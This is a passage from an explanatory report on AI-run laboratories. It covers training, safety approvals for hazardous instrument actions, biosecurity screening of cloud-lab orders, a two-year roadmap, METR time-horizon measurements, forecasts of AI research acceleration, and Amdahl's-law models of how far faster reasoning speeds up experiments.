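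Reagents can cost little by comparison. The 2.4 litres of reaction mixture in GPT-5's campaign would cost roughly $4,000 at the previous record's price per litre, excluding labour and waste. Materials are a bigger constraint for small projects. LabApprentice's builders, for instance, skipped a control run of their gel experiment to save materials.

### People who know both the science and the machines

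The Innovative Genomics Institute runs its $1 million system with one automation engineer and one microbiologist, and neither could easily do the other's job. The engineer might not notice that the wrong microbes were growing, and the microbiologist might not be able to restart a robot.

Angelopoulos and colleagues say that chemists and other physical scientists get little training in programming automated experiments. Their agent does some of this programming, but they tested it only in simulated laboratories. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) argues that automation makes hands-on experience even more important, because users need a sense of how experiments go wrong.

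Automation could also make that experience harder to get if students spend their time watching robots instead of doing experiments. Hung and colleagues note that many students may find monitoring and maintaining robots at least as dull as ordinary bench work. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues suggest using simulated laboratories to train people who lack access to real ones. Trainees could learn to plan a campaign this way, but they are less likely to learn to recognize a worn pipette or a damp powder.

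### Physical hazards

Hung and colleagues were surprised to find that researchers preferred not to automate tasks they considered unsafe, even though robots can keep people away from dangerous materials. One concern was that people and robots usually share a room, so a robot that doesn't recognise a spill or a leak may carry on working and endanger the people nearby.

*Self-Building Labs* includes the usual safeguards: limits on the robot's speed and force, sensors that stop it after an unexpected contact, and a way for people to halt everything. These safeguards can slow the work. The Liverpool robot moves slowly for safety, which is one reason it took about seven hours to complete a paracetamol run that took a chemist three.

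These measures reduce the danger from a moving arm but don't make the chemistry safe. Zhu and colleagues propose sorting instrument operations into four safety classes and requiring a person's approval for hazardous or irreversible ones. Each approval would apply only to the exact settings the person saw. If an agent got permission to heat a sample to 60 °C and then changed the temperature to 90 °C, it would have to ask again. A tired operator could still approve a bad request.

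Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend giving agents more freedom when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and extending that freedom only as evidence of reliability builds up. For high-stakes actions, they also want a check against measurements that the agent doesn't control. A separate thermometer, for example, could prevent an agent from opening a hot vessel because of a faulty reading.

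### Screening orders to cloud laboratories

Cloud laboratories let people run experiments without owning equipment or knowing how to use it. Some biosecurity researchers worry that this could also help people with harmful aims. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, says in Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) that biology has traditionally been hard to control, which has offered some protection. Endy is enthusiastic about AI in research and thinks suitable rules are achievable, but wants governments to act well before a disaster. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, expects a "culture clash" when members of the public can investigate scientific questions for themselves.

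Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a proposal from RAND, a US research organisation, for cloud laboratories to verify their customers' identities and form a security consortium. The proposal is modelled on the gene-synthesis industry, where companies that make DNA to order already regulate themselves. Screening by cloud laboratories remains largely voluntary.

Checking a customer's identity doesn't show whether an experiment is safe, so a laboratory may also need to review the experiment. Strict checks could exclude independent researchers and small institutions, which have much to gain from shared equipment. Voluntary checks are less burdensome but offer little protection if some laboratories don't take part. Laboratories can instead have people decide what the machines are allowed to make, as OpenAI and Molecule.one did in their chemistry campaign. This is manageable for one project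 but harder for a service that receives orders from many customers.

### The two-year roadmap

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues published their roadmap in July 2026 through Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with funding from the US Department of Energy. It updates a 2025 plan for connecting autonomous laboratories at different institutions. They argue that the main obstacle is now verifying possible discoveries rather than producing them.

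Their main example is the correction to A-Lab's results. They also cite MatterGen, an AI model that designs materials. Critics argued that a compound its developers highlighted had the same structure as a compound that had been known for decades and was in the model's training data. As of July, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues knew of no system that had made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it experimentally without human help. In the closest cases, people ran the experiments, critics disputed the novelty, or the whole project took place on a computer.

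The roadmap keeps the 14 milestones of the earlier plan and adds four, with deadlines in the first or second year:

| Area | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments and computing | Common instrument interfaces (partly achieved) | Workflows across institutions (partly achieved); open computing network with fault tolerance and digital twins (open); national instrument framework (open) |
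| Data | AI-generated descriptions of data (partly achieved) | Data shared across institutions (open); rapid processing with records of how AI was used (partly achieved) |
| Orchestration | Language models that direct other methods, with verification (partly achieved) | Knowledge combined across facilities (open) |
| Agent interfaces | Standard interfaces across suppliers (revised) | Secure coordination in under a second (open); networks in which agents find one another (partly achieved) |
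| Education | National education consortium (open) | Virtual laboratories and tests of how well people work with AI (open) |
| Verification | Checks throughout an experiment (new); benchmark for reproducibility and efficiency (new) | – |
| Safety and governance | Screening before digital designs become physical experiments (new) | Agent identities and rules that work across institutions (new) |

None of the original 14 has been fully achieved. Six are partly achieved, seven are open, and the team rewrote one after MCP and a similar standard for communication between agents became widely used. Progress was fastest where better language models helped directly, since a laboratory can switch to a better model in a day, and slowest where institutions had to cooperate, such as in agreeing on a data format.

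Ferreira da Silva and colleagues are assessing their own plan and call the ratings provisional. Few of the milestones in their summary have a measurable target, so it may be hard to tell whether the field has met them. For example, a standard could be rated "partly achieved" whether two laboratories use it or two hundred do.

The milestones also leave out much of the work that keeps people in the laboratory, including restocking, cleaning and overnight repairs. The roadmap does say that robots and sample handling have improved more slowly than software, and it calls for equipment that is easier to rearrange. The planned benchmark could include the missing work by counting how many times a person has to step in per 100 samples.

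## How fast could self-improving laboratories advance? Models and forecasts

The Oak Ridge roadmap plans two years ahead, and most of its milestones concern interfaces, shared data and checks. Some forecasters expect much larger changes in that time. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. That forecast is about research done on computers. Laboratories also have to wait for cells to grow and furnaces to heat, so their pace depends on how much of a project's time better software can save and how many experiments it can make unnecessary.

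### The case for rapid progress

The argument starts with AI research, where better models will arrive sooner if models do more of the work of building their successors. A laboratory can switch to a better model in a day, and that model may need fewer experiments to reach the same result. Companies can also run as many copies of a model as their computers can handle, build more robots to work in parallel, and replace some physical tests with simulations.

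King applies similar reasoning to science as a whole and thinks thousands of AI scientists could work together on a single problem. King thinks machines can already do each part of research separately, and that the remaining problem is to integrate the parts. The Nobel Turing Challenge aims for AI that makes Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050, and King thinks progress is ahead of schedule. But if integration is the main problem, laboratories may advance slowly, since connecting one more instrument can take a year.

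In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which he says suggests that skill matters more than long series of experiments. Some discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.

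Amodei guesses that AI smarter than Nobel prizewinners, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, could make discoveries like CRISPR at least ten times as fast. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. But examples like CRISPR are easy to pick in hindsight. A stronger test would also count the ideas from the 1980s that looked equally promising but led nowhere, because an AI would have had to test those too.

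### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known evidence that models are improving quickly comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers usually time skilled people on each task, have an agent attempt it six times, and fit a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. The curve has roughly this form:

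P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon and β = 1 would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work.

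The longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon would grow about 3.3-fold in a year at the old rate and tenfold at the new one. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

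METR's time horizon trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

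Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

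Forecasts based on the trend have sometimes been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative. The 27-hour horizon measured in November is close to that forecast, although METR used a different set of tasks.

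#### From software tasks to research

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can usually score the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, also finds a recent acceleration, mostly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easier.

Progress on judgment is less clear. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Choosing what a laboratory should test is more like designing an evaluation than like fixing a program.

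Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates of AI time horizons with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from assignments that nobody could have completed, as Naam discusses. Even so, the gap is large enough to be a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary research. In October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given.

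### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project bases its November forecast largely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.7).

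They then predict when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human ones without AI:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in models' "research taste", including skill at choosing AI experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reports of how much AI speeds up people's work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
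| Extend the gain in software research for each point on a combined benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of the methods share evidence from Anthropic, so the agreement among these dates supports the forecast less than it seems to. Lifland and colleagues also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. They published the forecast quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

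AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an easier milestone, automated coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also wrote that forecasting from time horizons has a serious weakness, because nobody knows what horizon, if any, would be long enough to automate coding.

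Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. This could mean that the model was wrong or that METR's estimate is too high. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

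*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns would prevent further acceleration. This may be the most important finding for the rapid case, but METR was examining an AI company, whose experiments run on computers. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which they equate with automating all white-collar work. Such AI would plan and analyse experiments very well, but an eight-hour measurement would still take eight hours.

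### The case for slow progress

Amodei's essay also discusses the limits. Economists use "marginal return" to mean how much one more unit of labour or capital adds. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei proposes asking how much additional intelligence would add, and lists what could limit the gain: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human institutions, and the laws of physics.

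For laboratories, the speed of the outside world is probably the most important of these. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and experiments often have to happen in sequence because each depends on the last. A manufacturer that wants to know how a coating ages over ten years can heat it to speed this up, but then has to show that heating changes the coating in the same way as ten years of ageing. New robots also have to be paid for, built and connected.

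Amodei expects AI to find ways around some limits. For example, researchers might develop cell cultures to investigate questions they now study in animals. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), an economist agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects human failings and existing laws and institutions to slow progress more than Amodei does. In drug development, a laboratory that finds candidates ten times as fast could only lengthen the queue for clinical trials.

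### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that can use them. The same arithmetic applies to research. If a share p of a project's time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, in ten rounds. Each round has six days of planning and analysis and four days of growing yeast, as in Adam's experiments. If planning and analysis become 100 times faster, p is 0.6 and s is 100:

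speed-up = 1 / (0.4 + 0.006) ≈ 2.5

The project now takes 40.6 days. An infinitely fast model would save only another 0.6 days, so any larger saving has to come from the laboratory work.

| Change to the 100-day project | Days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and analysis 100 times faster | 40.6 | 2.5 |
| Half as many rounds, with planning at the old speed | 50 | 2 |
| Both changes | 20.3 | 4.9 |
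| All ten rounds of experiments at once, with fast planning | 4.6 | 22 |

Halving the number of rounds doubles the speed however fast the model is, so this gain multiplies with any gain from a faster model. Running every experiment at once saves far more time, but it gives up the closed loop, in which earlier results guide later experiments. Language models may lose less from this than standard optimisers do, as o3 did in the Liverpool group's simulations when experiments were run in batches of ten instead of one at a time.

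More robots can also work on separate projects. Five identical laboratories with fast planning would complete about 12 times as many projects a year as the original, though each project would still take 40.6 days. Amodei similarly distinguishes the unavoidable delay in each line of research from the number of lines that can run in parallel. This is why he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one year.

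#### How large is p?

The 60% in this example is an assumption, and real values vary widely. In LabApprentice's first pouring run, reasoning and programming took 86% of the recorded time, so a model that responded instantly would have cut that time to about a seventh. The recorded time excluded instrument readings and waiting. In GPT-5's campaign at Ginkgo, the model took about an hour per round and the usual incubation took 20 hours. An instant model would have shortened those two stages by 5%, and the six-month campaign by roughly 0.1%.

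Faster planning would help most in laboratories where people or slow agents now plan the experiments. A laboratory that already uses a fast model would gain more from needing fewer rounds of experiments, or from having its reagents ready on time.

#### What this means for self-improvement

Suppose the system in the 100-day example halves its planning time after every project. Its projects would take 100, 70, 55 and 47.5 days, eventually approaching 40. Even though the planner would keep improving exponentially, each later project would finish only slightly faster than the one before.

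Slow experiments also leave fewer chances to improve. At 40 days per project, the system could learn from about nine consecutive projects a year. If each made it 10% better at research, it would be 2.4 times as good after a year. Anthropic's automated researchers, whose training runs took about 30 minutes, could learn from dozens of results a day. A laboratory can narrow this gap by learning from individual steps, as LabApprentice did when it adjusted its pours. But the laboratory can't learn which long experiments were worth doing until they finish.

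### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of a project stays the same size. Economists use a more general formula, the constant-elasticity production function, when one input can partly replace another. Applied to a laboratory whose reasoning becomes A times as productive while its experimental capacity stays fixed, it gives

output = [pA<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − p)]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

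The number ρ determines how easily reasoning can replace experiments. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is zero when one input can't replace the other at all. With p = 0.6 and A = 100:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times |
| 0.67 | 4.7 times |
| 1 (the limit as ρ approaches 0) | 16 times |

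If the elasticity of substitution between reasoning and experiments is 0.5, the model gives the same answer as Amdahl's law. If it is 1, the same improvement in reasoning gives a result more than six times as large. Much of the disagreement between the rapid and slow cases is about this number. People who expect rapid progress think a good enough scientist, human or artificial, can use theory, old data and simulation to avoid most experiments, while those who expect slow progress think scientists can learn many facts about cells and materials only by testing them.

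Some evidence suggests that a language model's knowledge can substitute for experiments. In the Liverpool simulations, the best hybrid of a language model and an optimiser got about as far in 25 experiments as the optimiser alone did in 150. However, the chemistry was familiar, and the optimiser started with no knowledge. In tests by Akke and colleagues with newer models and stronger optimisers, knowing the real chemistry removed the need for only about one batch of experiments in ten.

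Simulation can replace a test only when the simulator already accounts for the factors that determine the result. The agent in *Self-Building Labs* could predict when liquid would reach the end of a tube because that kind of flow is well understood. A simulator of an unfamiliar reaction would need data from the experiments it was supposed to replace.

### Compounding errors

An agent that does each step of a procedure correctly 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error in about 82% of attempts, if errors are independent:

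0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.82

Over 100 steps the figure falls to 37%. At 99.9% per step it would be 90%.

Errors can cancel out the gain from faster planning. Suppose the 40.6-day project has 20 critical steps, each with a 1% chance of an error that ruins the result but is discovered only at the end. The laboratory would need an average of 1.22 attempts, so the speed-up would fall from 2.5 to 2.0. With 100 such steps, the speed-up would be 0.9, which means the project would take longer than the original would if people made no mistakes. Catching each error immediately and repeating only that step would add about 1% to the number of steps. A better way to check results could therefore help a laboratory more than a faster model.

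METR's time horizons don't help much here, because they describe tasks that agents complete 50% or 80% of the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, and measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

Errors can also build up from one round of self-improvement to the next. Liu and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen change can degrade a system's abilities, and that gains in one round don't guarantee gains in the next. If each saved change has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row are sound is about 60%. Finding a bad change in a laboratory would take further experiments.

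### What would decide between the two cases

The two sides disagree about quantities that researchers could measure, and have measured some of them:

| Quantity | What the rapid case needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks that AI can do | Continued fast growth | Doubling about every 3.6 months on checkable tasks |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | A growing effect | About 1.7 times at Anthropic, from largely redacted evidence |
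| Share of project time spent on planning and analysis | A large share | Known for a few runs, and ranges from under 1% to 86% |
| Experiments needed for a given result | A large and continuing fall | Measured in simulations and recorded data, but not in matched physical campaigns |
| Success per physical step | Well above 99% for long procedures | About 98% in BioAgent's long tasks |
| Human interventions per 100 samples | Close to zero | Rarely published |
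| Gain in the ability to improve, per round | A gain that doesn't shrink | No direct test in a laboratory |

The best-measured quantities concern software, which is partly why forecasts for AI research are much more detailed than forecasts for laboratories. These quantities matter least to a laboratory where growing samples already takes longer than running the model. The most important quantity there is the number of experiments needed for a given result, which the comparison at Ginkgo's scale described earlier would measure.

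The share of time spent on planning would be much easier to measure. LabApprentice recorded separate times for reasoning, robot movement and waiting. A laboratory with orchestration software could publish the same breakdown for a whole project, including the days it spent waiting for deliveries or repairs.
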